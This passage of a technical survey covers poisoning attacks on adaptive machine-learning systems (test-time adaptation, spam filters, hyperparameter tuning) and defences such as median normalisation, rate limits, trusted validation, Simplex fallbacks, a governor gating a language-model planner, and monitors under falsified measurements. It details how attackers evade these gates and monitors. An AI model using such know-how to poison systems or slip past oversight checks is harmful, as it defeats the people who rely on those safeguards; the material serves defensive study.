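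Kloft and Laskov analysed a related safeguard based on false alarms. As an attacker drags the average away, more honest traffic falls outside the radius and gets flagged. If the share of honest traffic flagged exceeds a limit, the monitor returns to a saved safe state and temporarily stops learning. With a limit of 0.5% and an attacker supplying 10% of the data, their formula caps the average shift at about 0.12 of a radius. The monitor must measure its false alarms reliably, so they suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, before learning from it.

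A one-day delay does only modest harm, but the reset itself can do more. Real changes in the environment also make legitimate traffic look abnormal, so the safeguard may stop the monitor from learning just when learning matters most. An attacker could try to cause this. Arunkumar and colleagues measured a similar weakness in ConfGuard, where sensor changes designed to set off the monitor made the system refer 96.1% of decisions to a person. The attack was easy to notice, but it left few decisions to the automatic system.

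## Poisoning the data that the retuner learns from

An input to a fixed classifier affects only the output for that input. When a retuner learns from incoming data, each input also becomes training data, so someone who can only send inputs has some influence over how the system treats other people's inputs. Slow manipulation of a baseline changes what the monitor accepts as normal, while poisoned training data change the base system itself.

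Test-time adaptation is the clearest case, because the model learns from each new input or batch as it arrives. The usual methods need no labels, and they update the model without waiting for an alarm or passing the update through a gate.

### How a model adapts to each batch

A network trained on clear photographs makes many more mistakes in fog or poor light. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) measured this in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, using CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small pictures in ten categories with added noise, blur, fog and similar faults. A fixed network misclassified 44% of the pictures. Seven methods of test-time adaptation reduced the error rate to between 16% and 21%.

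Most of these methods rely on batch normalisation. As an image passes through the network, each layer computes many numbers, called features, and rescales each one:

z′ = γ × (z − μ) / σ + β

Here z is the feature's value, μ its average and σ its standard deviation. The network learns the scale γ and the offset β during training. In a fixed network, μ and σ also come from the training data. An adaptive network recomputes them from the current batch, which might contain 200 images. If fog lowers a feature by 2 in every image, the batch average also falls by 2, and the subtraction removes the effect of the fog.

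A method called TENT also adjusts γ and β to make the network's predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities the network gives to the categories, calculated with natural logarithms. A 60/40 split between two categories has an entropy of 0.67 and a 90/10 split has 0.33, so TENT changes γ and β to move predictions from the first toward the second. Like any learning from a model's own answers, this can make the model worse even without an attacker. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 categories, Su's team found that TENT misclassified 60% of images, compared with 46% for the fixed network.

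Both steps let unrelated images affect each other. A malicious image shifts μ and σ for every image in its batch, but only while that batch is processed. It also shifts γ and β, and those changes carry over to later batches.

### Attacks through a shared batch

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed how much harm this link can do in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. Their attacker chose one harmless image in a batch of 200 and tried to make the network give it a particular wrong label by altering only the attacker's own images. The attacker knew the network's parameters and could see every other image in the batch. The ranges below cover six adaptation methods.

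| Dataset | Malicious images per batch | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 (5%) | 23% to 26% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 (10%) | 46% to 55% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 83% to 93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 (5%) | 26% to 47% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 (10%) | 72% to 94% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 (20%) | nearly 100% |
| ImageNet-C (larger photographs, 1,000 categories) | 5 (2.5%) | 58% to 81% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 (5%) | 93% to 99% |
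| ImageNet-C | 20 (10%) | 100% |

The attack targeted only the recomputed μ and σ. Methods that also updated γ and β were nearly as vulnerable in most tests, so the shared normalisation step accounts for most of the damage.

An attacker can also try to make the predictions worse for every user. In a network that only recomputed μ and σ, making 20% of the images malicious raised the error rate on the harmless ones from 11% to 28% on CIFAR-10-C and from 35% to 58% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, making 10% of the images malicious raised it from 48% to 79%. A provider that checked some results by hand would soon notice such a change. But the team also built a version of the targeted attack designed to keep the other predictions correct. With 40 malicious images per batch on CIFAR-10-C, this version still succeeded more than 75% of the time and lowered accuracy on the other images by only about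 2 percentage points.

The attacker in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) had much less information. It could send images to the target network but could not see the network's parameters or outputs. The attacker prepared the poisoned images on a substitute network trained on similar data.

One target used test-time training (TTT), which gives the network a second task of recognising whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The system rotates each incoming image itself, so it can train on this task without labels, and the two tasks share most of the network. TTT updates the network after every image, so an attacker's images don't need to be in the same batch as anyone else's. Ten poisoned images cut the network's accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%. When poisoned images made up a tenth of the data, accuracy fell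 by only about 6 points, probably because training on the harmless images kept reversing some of the damage. The team tried four defences, including adversarial training and reducing the number of colour levels in each image, and none was effective.

### A more realistic attacker

Su and colleagues argue that these experiments may exaggerate the danger. A cloud service updates its model on its own servers, so outsiders can't see the current parameters. Customers can't see each other's images either, and a user who sends a very large number of queries may attract attention. Su and colleagues also object that Cong's attacker sent all its poisoned data before the model began adapting to anyone else's data.

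Their own attacker has a copy of the original model, which is often public. It sends images to the deployed model and trains its copy to give the same answers. It then uses the copy to prepare two kinds of poisoned images. The first kind leaves the model very unsure, which causes large updates. The model classifies the second kind confidently but wrongly, so these images get past any filter that discards uncertain ones.

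The table gives error rates on harmless images from CIFAR-10-C, using whichever poison did more damage.

| Adaptation method | No attack | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned | 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | about 20% | 39% | 62% | 74% |
| EATA, which discards uncertain images | 18% | 22% | 28% | 45% |
| SAR, which also favours stable parameters | 19% | 20% | 21% | 27% |
| CoTTA, which averages its parameters over time | 16% | not reported | not reported | 18% |

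When a tenth of the data is poisoned, TENT loses most of its advantage over the fixed network, which has an error rate of 44%. When a fifth is poisoned, TENT does much worse than the fixed network. CoTTA remains far better than the fixed network even when half the data is poisoned. The realistic attacker is therefore still a serious threat to simple methods, but adaptation can be worth using.

The test is unrealistic in some ways. Most of the team's experiments use 50% poisoned data, which an attacker on a busy service could hardly supply. The test also lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, although Wu's main tests set no limit.

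The team then added protections one at a time to simple entropy minimisation, again with half the data poisoned.

| Protection | Error under confident, wrong poison | Error under uncertain poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 74% |
| Discard uncertain images | 46% | 36% |
| Also require the same answer for altered copies of an image | 24% | 20% |
| Also average the parameters over time | 20% | 20% |

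The error rate in the last row is close to the rate without an attack. The averaging keeps 99.9% of the old average at each step, so poisoned data has to persist for a long time to have much effect, with the usual tradeoff of slower adaptation.

### Replacing the mean with the median

A single extreme value can move an average as far as an attacker likes. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the average in batch normalisation with the median.

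Suppose a feature has the value 1 in nine harmless images and 101 in one malicious image. The mean is (9 × 1 + 101) / 10 = 11, but the median is 1. Ordinary normalisation subtracts 11 from each harmless value and leaves −10, while MedBN subtracts 1 and leaves 0. If the attacker raises the 101 to 1,001, the mean rises to 101 and the median is still 1.

The team proved that if malicious values make up less than half the batch, they can shift the median but can't push it outside the range of the harmless values. If an attacker places 20% of the values above all the harmless ones, the median moves to the 62.5th percentile of the harmless values. If the harmless values are normally distributed, that is 0.32 standard deviations above their own median. The table compares this calculation with the success of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C.

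| Malicious share | Largest shift of the median, in standard deviations | Attack success with the mean | Attack success with MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 22% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 42% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.32 | 84% | 19% |
| 30% | 0.57 | 97% | 27% |
| 40% | 0.97 | 99% | 38% |

MedBN also preserved most of the benefit of adaptation. The next table shows error rates for a network that only recomputes its normalisation statistics. The last two columns show results under attacks designed to cause as many wrong predictions as possible. In these attacks, 20% of the images were malicious on the two CIFAR datasets and 10% on ImageNet-C.

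| Dataset | No attack, mean | No attack, MedBN | Under attack, mean | Under attack, MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 14.9% | 15.2% | 31.0% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40.1% | 40.8% | 59.8% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet-C | 66.6% | 69.6% | 81.5% | 69.7% |

Using the median raises the error rate by less than one percentage point on the smaller images and about three on ImageNet-C. It removes almost all the damage from this attack on ImageNet-C, but on CIFAR-10-C the attack still adds seven points.

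Some of the remaining weakness may come from σ. MedBN calculates σ from the mean squared distance to the median, and an attacker can manipulate this mean in the same way as before. In the example above, the malicious value gives σ² = 100² / 10 = 1,000, so σ is about 32. Dividing by σ shrinks a difference of 1 between two harmless values to about 0.03, which makes the images harder to tell apart. Park's team also tried a median-based measure of spread, which gave a strong defence but reduced accuracy substantially, so they kept the mean.

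### Attacks on the newer defences

In Park's main tests the attacker knew about the defence, but the median made attacks hard to plan. Programs that create malicious images usually make many small changes and check how each one affects the result. A small change to any value other than the middle one doesn't change the median, so the program can't tell whether that change helped.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, avoided this problem by preparing their images on the original network, which uses the ordinary mean. The images also succeeded against MedBN about 80% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 19% in Park's test, because the two attacks have different goals. But the result shows that part of MedBN's protection came from making attacks hard to compute rather than impossible.

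The new attack affects only images that carry a trigger, such as a small patch or a wave pattern. An attacker might put a sticker on a road sign and wait for other people's cameras to photograph it. The attacker also sends images of their own in the same batch, which make the adapting network give every image with the trigger a wrong label that the attacker has chosen. The attacker knows the original network but not the adaptation method or the other users' images. In the tests, images with the trigger made up 5% of the data.

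| Dataset | Success with the wave pattern | Success with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 90% to 96% | 79% to 93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67% to 81% | 88% to 93% |
| ImageNet-C | 95% to 97% | 88% to 92% |

These ranges cover five adaptation methods. Without the attacker's images, the trigger produced the chosen label less than 4% of the time.

Earlier targeted attacks tend to make the network give similar harmless images the same wrong label, which suddenly becomes common. In the new attack the mix of labels stayed close to normal, so a monitor that tracked only the mix would have little to detect. Filters that discard uncertain images didn't help either, because the network was more confident about the malicious images than about the harmless ones. Park's team had found a similar weakness in two such filters. Malicious images made up 20% of the batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards.

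CoTTA did better, limiting the attack's success rate to about 13%. The rate rose to about 41% when the attackers also blurred, cropped or flipped their malicious images, even though they had not designed the attack for CoTTA. This weakens Su's reassuring result but doesn't overturn it, because Su's team measured general errors rather than triggered ones.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents a newer defence with a similar limit. It reports that the defence's protection hardly changed against a stronger standard attack, but collapsed against one designed around the random image alterations the defence uses. The paper therefore claims protection only against attackers who prepare their images on a different model. Other work extends the threat to new settings. For example, *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) presents an attack on federated systems, in which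 each client adapts a model to its own data.

These results come from image benchmarks in which researchers assembled the batches. A real attacker would have to get enough images into the right batch, or feed them to a model that keeps its updates from one batch to the next. This is easiest on a service that pools images from many customers. Strangers have fewer opportunities to attack a camera that adapts only to its own view, although they could still place objects in front of it.

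### False reports and misleading spam

Spam filters have faced poisoning for much longer, because many learn from users' reports. Bursztein saw spammers file false reports at Gmail, but spammers can also poison a filter without filing any.

Suppose a filter has learned from 10,000 legitimate messages and 10,000 spam messages, and scores each word by

share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

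The spammer sends 200 messages, about 1% of the training data, each containing a long list of ordinary words. Users correctly report them as spam. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam with it before | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "meeting" | 500 | 10 | 2% | 29% |
| "catchment" | 20 | 0 | 0% | 91% |

Poisoning affects rare words most, because the filter has seen few legitimate messages that contain them. For example, a water engineer's technical mail might now go to the spam folder. This helps explain why Nelson and colleagues' 2008 attack on SpamBayes needed to poison only 1% of the training messages.

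Checking the labels doesn't help here, since every label is correct. Counting near-identical messages only once does help, because the 200 messages then add a single example and the score for "catchment" rises to only about 5%. The spammer can respond by varying the messages, which takes more work. The provider's gate, which tests whether the new filter blocks legitimate mail, should also catch the change, but only if the test messages include some of the affected words.

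### Poisoning the choice of hyperparameters

Poisoned data can also affect how the retuner learns. If a retuner chooses its own hyperparameters by scoring them on held-back data from the same source as its training data, the attacker influences both sets of data.

Suppose a spam filter tracks the average number of links in legitimate messages, which is 2. Each week the retuner updates this average using a type of moving average found in some control charts. It gives the new week's average a weight of s, the hyperparameter, and the old average a weight of 1 − s.

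One week an attacker supplies 10% of the messages marked "not spam", each with 12 links. The other messages average 2 links, so the week's average becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 in both the training data and the held-back data. The retuner compares three values of s by their squared error.

| s | New average | Error on held-back data with poison (average 3) | Error on trusted data (average 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
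| 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

On the poisoned data, s = 1 looks best, so the retuner picks it and the filter's average moves by a full link. When the retuner uses trusted data, it picks s = 0.1, and the average moves only a tenth as far. The poisoned setting may also remain after the attack ends. If s stays at 1, the filter will give past data no weight when it takes in next week's data, whether or not the new data are poisoned.

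With trusted data, automatic tuning works as a defence because it makes the retuner more cautious when recent data are misleading. But the trusted data must be up to date. If the true average had risen to 3, tuning on an old test set would still select s = 0.1 and hold back a correct change.

Some defences depend on hyperparameters that an attacker could target in this way. To resist their own attack, Wu and colleagues mixed the normalisation statistics from training with those of the current batch:

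μ = τ × μ(training) + (1 − τ) × μ(batch)

With τ = 0.6, a shift in the batch average has only 40% of its usual effect. In adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C, this setting lowered the success rate of attacks with 10% malicious images to about 20% without reducing accuracy. Higher values reduced accuracy. If a retuner set τ automatically and poisoned data lowered it to 0.2, the effect of such a shift would double to 80%. Wu's team set τ by hand, so this risk is an inference from the formula.

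### Comparing the defences

The median and similar robust statistics take little compute and work immediately. But they protect only against a minority of unusual values, and the attack by Nguyen and Nguyen shows that an attacker can still evade them.

A provider can also limit how much each source contributes. In the spam example from the first section, honest users move about 100 messages a day out of the spam folder. An attacker with ten accounts can match them by making ten reports a day from each. If the provider counts only one report per account each day, the attacker's share falls from half to about 9%, and getting back to half takes 100 accounts. But honest users who report a lot of mail lose influence too.

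For a network as sensitive as those in Wu's ImageNet-C tests, the limit would need to be very strict. Five malicious images in a batch of 200 were often enough, so two cooperating users could exceed that number with three images each. The strictest limit is to adapt to each image separately and then discard the change, so that no input can affect another. Wu and colleagues note that methods that adapt to single images avoid their attack but usually perform worse. TTT can restart from the original network for every image, but Cong and colleagues report that the version that keeps its updates performs much better.

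Delaying the use of new data gives the provider time to close fake accounts and remove their data before the retuner learns from it. A delay also prevents malicious images from affecting others in the same batch, because the network classifies the whole batch before learning from any of it. A spam filter can wait a day, but a driverless car that enters fog needs to adapt within seconds, so a delay would remove most of the benefit of retuning. If nobody recognises the malicious data during the delay, the retuner will still learn from it later.

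A trusted validation set tests the result of retuning, whatever the source of the data. Suppose staff label 1,000 images and the network normally gets 15% of them wrong. Chance alone moves this figure by about 1.1 percentage points, so a rise to 31%, as in Park's test of the unprotected network, would be obvious. A rise of 2 points, as in Wu's less visible attack, would be easy to mistake for chance. The set would not reveal the trigger attack unless some of its images happened to carry the trigger. It also requires labelling, which test-time adaptation was meant to avoid.

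These defences have different gaps, so combining them makes sense. A mail provider can limit each account, hold reports for a day and test every new filter on hand-labelled mail, because its filter doesn't have to update immediately. A system that has to adapt within seconds can't hold data for long or wait for new labels, so it depends more on robust statistics, slow averaging and a way to return to an earlier model.

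## Limits on what the retuner may change

In most of the attacks described so far, the retuner makes a harmful change because its data seem to justify it. Engineers can't foresee every misleading pattern, and they can rarely verify a retuner that learns. But they can let an untrusted part of the system propose changes and have a small, trusted part decide which ones take effect. The trusted part only has to recognise unacceptable changes, which is often much easier than finding good ones.

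The computer scientist Lui Sha set out this principle in a 2001 article and illustrated it with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't verify a faster one. They let the fast program reorder a list, but not add, remove or alter items. When it finishes, a simple check goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, however often someone rewrites the fast program. This restriction on changing items is as necessary as the check, because without it a program could pass by returning an empty list.

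Few retuners have such a complete test. No quick check can show that a new spam filter classifies all mail correctly, so most gates test for narrower properties.

### A governor for network security

*Autonomy in Check* (Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate called a governor for networks that carry both urgent and routine traffic, such as alarms and ordinary readings in a hospital ward. The retuner is an automated planner that watches the traffic and responds to suspected attacks. If an attacker manipulates its observations, the planner could slow down the alarms or leave a hacked device connected.

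The planner can't change the network itself. It can only propose one of six actions, each with a fixed impact score:

- monitor the traffic (0)
- ask a person for approval (0)
- return to an earlier approved state (1)
- limit the rate of some traffic (2)
- send traffic to a more powerful computer for inspection (3)
- isolate non-critical devices (4)

The governor then applies five checks, and the proposal must pass all of them. The last column gives a comparable rule for the spam filter.

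| Check | What the governor requires | Comparable rule for a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Valid form | The action is on the list and its values are in range | The threshold stays between 0.80 and 0.95 |
| Protected traffic | No restriction applies to alarms | The filter never blocks an approved list of senders |
| Spare resources | Enough bandwidth remains for twice the normal alarm traffic | Retraining leaves enough computing power to deliver mail on time |
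| Time between changes | Half a second has passed since the last approved action on the same traffic | A week has passed since the last change |
| Proportion to evidence | The impact score is within a limit that depends on the evidence | A small rise in reports permits a new threshold but not a new model |

The limit in the last check is

limit = max(1, 4 × s × c)

The variable s is the apparent severity of the threat, from 0 to 1. The factor c depends on the uncertainty of the observations, which is also measured from 0 to 1. It equals 1 while uncertainty is at most 0.5, then falls linearly to 0 as uncertainty rises to 1. With a severity of 0.8 and low uncertainty, the limit is 3.2, which permits inspection but not isolation. If uncertainty rises to 0.75, the limit drops to 1.6, and the planner can only monitor, ask for approval or roll back.

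The governor issues a signed record for each action it approves. A separate program verifies the signature and can only choose among settings that engineers installed in advance. The planner therefore can't bypass the governor by sending commands directly.

The team ran the governor on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, connected to three wireless devices and a 5G test network. One planner followed fixed rules and another used a small language model. The governor's decisions took less than 0.06 milliseconds on average, and at least 99% took less than 0.13 milliseconds. Alarms arrived about as regularly with the governor as without it. That comparison used runs without an attack, so it shows that the governor adds little overhead but doesn't test whether it protects the alarms.

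Even when nobody was attacking, the language model produced only 51 usable proposals in 473 attempts, and the governor rejected 38 of them. Of those 38, 19 had an invalid form, such as a rate limit of zero; 5 would have restricted a device that sends alarms; and 14 were too drastic for the evidence.

The results under attack are weaker. In the first attack, the team suppressed alarm reports from two of the three devices before the planner received them. Uncertainty rose to 0.6, which the team counts as containment, but the factor c is still 0.8 at that level, so the limit falls by no more than a fifth. The governor also cannot make the planner act. If an attacker hides the signs of an attack, the planner will propose monitoring, which has an impact of 0 and so never exceeds the limit. An attacker may also be able to trigger overly strong actions by causing real congestion. This raises the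 apparent severity, and if all the measurements agree, uncertainty stays low and the governor permits stronger actions. The rule that protects alarms would still limit the damage.

In the second attack, a program sent the governor alternating proposals at twice the permitted rate. The governor's cooldown rejected 149 of the 300 proposals, so about half still took effect. In the third attack, the team sent bursts of traffic just after an approved change, before the new setting was fully in place. This gap lasted 2.6 milliseconds on average and let through about 1,300 bytes.

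Across the attacks, the governor let through 87% of the rule-based planner's proposals and 48% of the language model's. Ahmad and colleagues don't report how many of the proposals would have done harm, so the lower figure isn't evidence of better protection. The tests never triggered the spare-resources check or a rollback.

### Simplex and the states a fallback can rescue

A gate in a physical system often can't check whether a command is the right one. Sha's Simplex architecture instead allows any command that leaves the system in a state from which a simple, verified fallback could still keep it safe. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis written under Sha, describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

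Sha's main example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and works well over a wide range of conditions. The backup uses control rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years and which engineers understood well. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "admissible" if it satisfies every safety rule now, and "recoverable" if the fallback can also keep the system safe from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it hasn't hit the wall, but it isn't recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time.

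For a car whose fallback is to brake, the recoverable states are those in which

distance to the wall ≥ v² / (2b)

where v is the speed and b is the deceleration from braking. At 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour) and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 56.25 metres to stop. Suppose the switching rule runs every tenth of a second. At 58 metres from the wall the car can still stop, but a tenth of a second later it will be at 55 metres and it can't. The rule therefore has to look one step ahead and switch at 59.25 metres, or at about 60.4 metres if the adaptive controller might be accelerating at 3 metres per second squared.

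This approach is also called runtime assurance, and the untrusted controller can be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a turn in May 2016. The aircraft went into a dive, and an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In the X-15 accident, by contrast, the adaptive control system stayed engaged until the aircraft broke up, because switching it off was left to the pilot.

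The main advantage for a self-retuning system is that the safety argument doesn't depend on the adaptive controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when that controller changes. The retuner can therefore rewrite the controller freely, as long as it can't alter the fallback, the switching rule or the measurements those two use.

The argument depends on an accurate model of the physical system. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car in the example needs 112.5 metres to stop, so a rule calculated for dry roads would switch far too late. Concept drift can thus undermine the fallback as well as the adaptive controller. A designer can assume a wet road at all times, but then the fallback will often take over when it isn't needed. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*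 (2026) similarly concludes that a switching rule can only be as good as the designer's description of the recoverable states.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system whose fallback does not need to be verified in advance. The system checks planned sequences of commands while it runs, and keeps a sequence that has already passed in case the next one fails. The fallback can therefore be a powerful controller that nobody could verify beforehand, although the system has to finish each check in time. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions.

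The system also needs a rule for switching back from the fallback. If it returns to the adaptive controller as soon as the danger has passed, that controller may cause the same danger again, and control will alternate between the two. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore sets a minimum time under the fallback, long enough for the system to become stable.

Finally, the fallback has to be running when the system needs it. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash also stops the fallback or the switching rule, the design no longer protects the system. Sha recommends putting the fallback on a separate chip so that such crashes can't affect it.

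### Rollback

A spam filter has no physical safety limit comparable to a car's braking distance, but its provider can save each version and restore an earlier one if a change makes the filter worse. Deciding whether to do so requires a fair comparison between the new version and the old.

The best comparison runs both filters on the same trusted data. Suppose staff label 1,000 recent messages and the filters agree on 940. Of the other 60, the new filter is right on 38 and the old one on 22. If the filters were equally good, the new one would do at least this well about 3% of the time, so the result is reasonable evidence of an improvement. Messages on which the filters agree don't help show which is better, so leaving them out removes much of the noise.

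This evidence weakens as the retuner tests more candidates. If it proposes 100 filters that are no better than the old one, about three will pass the same test by luck. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) makes this point about systems that can also change which candidates they consider. Trusted data can certify an improvement only while the range of possible candidates stays limited. The provider can fix that range in advance, label fresh messages for each round of tests, or require a larger improvement as the retuner tries more candidates. The paper also suggests a cap on the total size of all updates, like the cap on baseline drift described earlier.

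Jürgen Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm needs no separate test data. It judges each change by how much reward the system has collected since. According to the formula in *A Comprehensive Overview and Survey of Recent Advances in Meta-Learning* (2020), a set of changes survives only if

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(c₁))/(t − c₁) < (R(t) − R(c₂))/(t − c₂) < …

Here t is the present time, R(t) is the total reward so far, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the times of the changes still in effect. The average reward since the first change must exceed the average over the whole run, and the average since each later change must be higher still. If the condition fails, the algorithm undoes the most recent change and checks again.

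Suppose a system has run for 100 steps, with changes at steps 40 and 70 (the figures are invented).

| Period | Reward | Steps | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 145 | 100 | 1.45 |
| Since the first change | 105 | 60 | 1.75 |
| Since the second change | 45 | 30 | 1.50 |

The second change fails because 1.50, though above the average for the whole run, is less than 1.75. The algorithm undoes that change and keeps the first, since 1.75 is more than 1.45. In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber explains that this method takes long-term effects into account, including whether one change prepares for later ones. He contrasts it with his theoretical Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change is useful.

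The success-story algorithm can't distinguish the effect of a change from the effects of other events at the same time. If the task became harder at step 70, the algorithm would undo the second change even if it had helped. A harmful change could survive because the task became easier. An attacker who can fake outcomes could exploit either effect, for example by sending false complaints after every good change. A side-by-side test on trusted data avoids this problem because both versions face the same conditions.

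Like retraining, rollback can't undo harm already done. If poisoned reports remain in the training data, the next retraining will bring the fault back. If a slow attack began before the provider saved its oldest version, none of the saved versions is clean.

An old version may also lack later fixes. If KataGo's developers had returned to the network they used before December 2022, the original cyclic attack would have worked again. An attacker who can trigger a rollback could therefore bring back a known weakness, so the provider should test the old version against recent attacks before restoring it.

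### Who checks the checker

The governor, the switching rule and the rollback test can all fail. A second monitor could check them, but it could fail too, and so could any monitor added to check it. Designers usually end the chain of checkers by making the last one simple enough to verify completely and preventing the rest of the system from changing it.

This works against faults in the checker's logic, but even a perfectly verified checker makes the wrong decision if its measurements are false. A second monitor may not help either. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will both miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but if they rely on the same measurements, an attacker who falsifies those measurements can evade both.

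In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) works out when a monitor can still protect a system whose measurements may be false. The system is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller moves traffic between neighbouring cells (the areas that each base station serves). If a cell comes too close to overload, the monitor hands control to a verified fallback. Some of the monitor's measurements come from phones, which an attacker can own, and others come from counters inside the base stations.

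The paper distinguishes two main attackers. The first uses real devices to create real traffic, so the measurements are accurate and the monitor switches to the fallback at the right moment. In a simulation, the fallback kept the network safe when the attacker added at most two sessions per time step. It failed at five because it couldn't move enough traffic, which better monitoring wouldn't have fixed.

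The second attacker can replace the values on up to q measurement channels and also influence the learned controller. To protect against this attacker, the monitor must still be able to work out the network's state after losing any 2q channels. The results do not cover a third attacker, who alters the base stations themselves.

A simple case shows why the number is 2q and not q. Suppose four sensors measure the same load, the safe limit is 1, and the attacker controls two sensors. The true load is 1.2, but the attacker makes those two report 0.5. The monitor has two readings of 1.2 and two of 0.5, and no way to calculate which pair is false. A fifth sensor that the attacker doesn't control would break the tie by also reading 1.2. In a phone network each channel measures something different, but traffic spreads between cells, so over time some channels also give information about other cells.

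The condition can be relaxed if safety depends on the load of only some cells or on the total, since the monitor may then not need the load of every cell. It can also be relaxed if the attacker cannot reach some channels, since the monitor can treat those as trusted. Al-Eryani calculated how many false channels a ring of six cells, with six channels from phones, could tolerate.

| Trusted counters | What the monitor must know | False channels it can tolerate |
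|---|---|---|
| 2 | The load of every cell | 1 |
| 2 | The load of one particular cell | 2 |
| 2 | The total load | 3 |
| 3 | The load of every cell | 6, if all are phone channels |

A third trusted counter makes such a large difference because the monitor can then work out the whole state from trusted data alone, without the phones. The counters' positions also matter. In this ring, two counters in neighbouring cells protected against more false channels than two placed far apart, although another network might give the opposite result.

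The calculation is sensitive to small errors in the model of the network. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from simulated data with an error of about 0.14%, the number of tolerable false channels in the first row rose from one to three. The increase was spurious because it relied on differences too small to detect in real measurements. A designer should count only differences clearly larger than the noise.

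### What a monitor can do when the condition fails

If the condition doesn't hold, the same measurements have at least two possible explanations, and the monitor must either be less safe or use the learned controller less. Al-Eryani tested five monitors against one such attack in a noise-free simulation where a load above 1 was unsafe.

| How the monitor uses the measurements | Highest load | Switch to the fallback |
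|---|---|---|
| Accepts the explanation the attacker prefers | 52.9 | Never |
| Finds the best overall fit (least squares) | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Switches as soon as the explanations disagree | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Switches when any possible explanation is close to unsafe | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| The same, but with an estimate several steps old | 18.5 | Step 18 |

The fourth monitor is the best choice in theory. Without noise, the true state is always among the possible explanations, so the monitor can't miss a real danger, and it interrupts the learned controller less readily than the third. The fifth row shows that the same rule fails if the monitor doesn't update its estimate.

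Al-Eryani describes the best-fit method as current practice, and it kept the network safe in this test. The extreme failure in the first row is therefore specific to one kind of monitor and isn't typical, although the best-fit method isn't guaranteed to withstand other attacks. The attack also required almost exact knowledge of the network. When the attacker's model was wrong by 1%, the false data revealed the attack in 92% of trials.

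Even with the fourth monitor, an attacker can force a switch to the fallback at any time by pushing the network close enough to the limit. This is much better than an undetected overload, but it makes the safety mechanism a target for the timing attacks described earlier.

All these results come from simulations of a simplified network. The exact condition holds only without noise, and it assumes that the attacker controls the same channels throughout. Al-Eryani reports that an attacker who keeps changing channels can defeat some designs that withstand one who stays on the same channels.

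### When another monitor helps

A monitor that judges a group of programs by whether their reports agree has no evidence of its own. Al-Eryani tested such a monitor on five programs that each read some of the network's measurements. When one program gave a wrong report, its trust score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But when the attacker falsified the measurements themselves, all five programs processed the false data correctly and continued to agree. No score fell below 0.48, while the load rose to 35 times the safe limit.

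Frost and Nieße (2026), in *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints*, found that the evidence monitors used mattered more than how the monitors were arranged. They studied programs that manage solar panels, wind turbines and batteries in a neighbourhood. An attacker falsified power values in the messages between these programs. They compared one central monitor, one monitor per program, and two ways of monitoring programs in groups. None reliably detected the attack from the timing and volume of messages. Detection was satisfactory only when monitors could read the values inside the messages. One monitor per program then worked best, and grouping brought no improvement.

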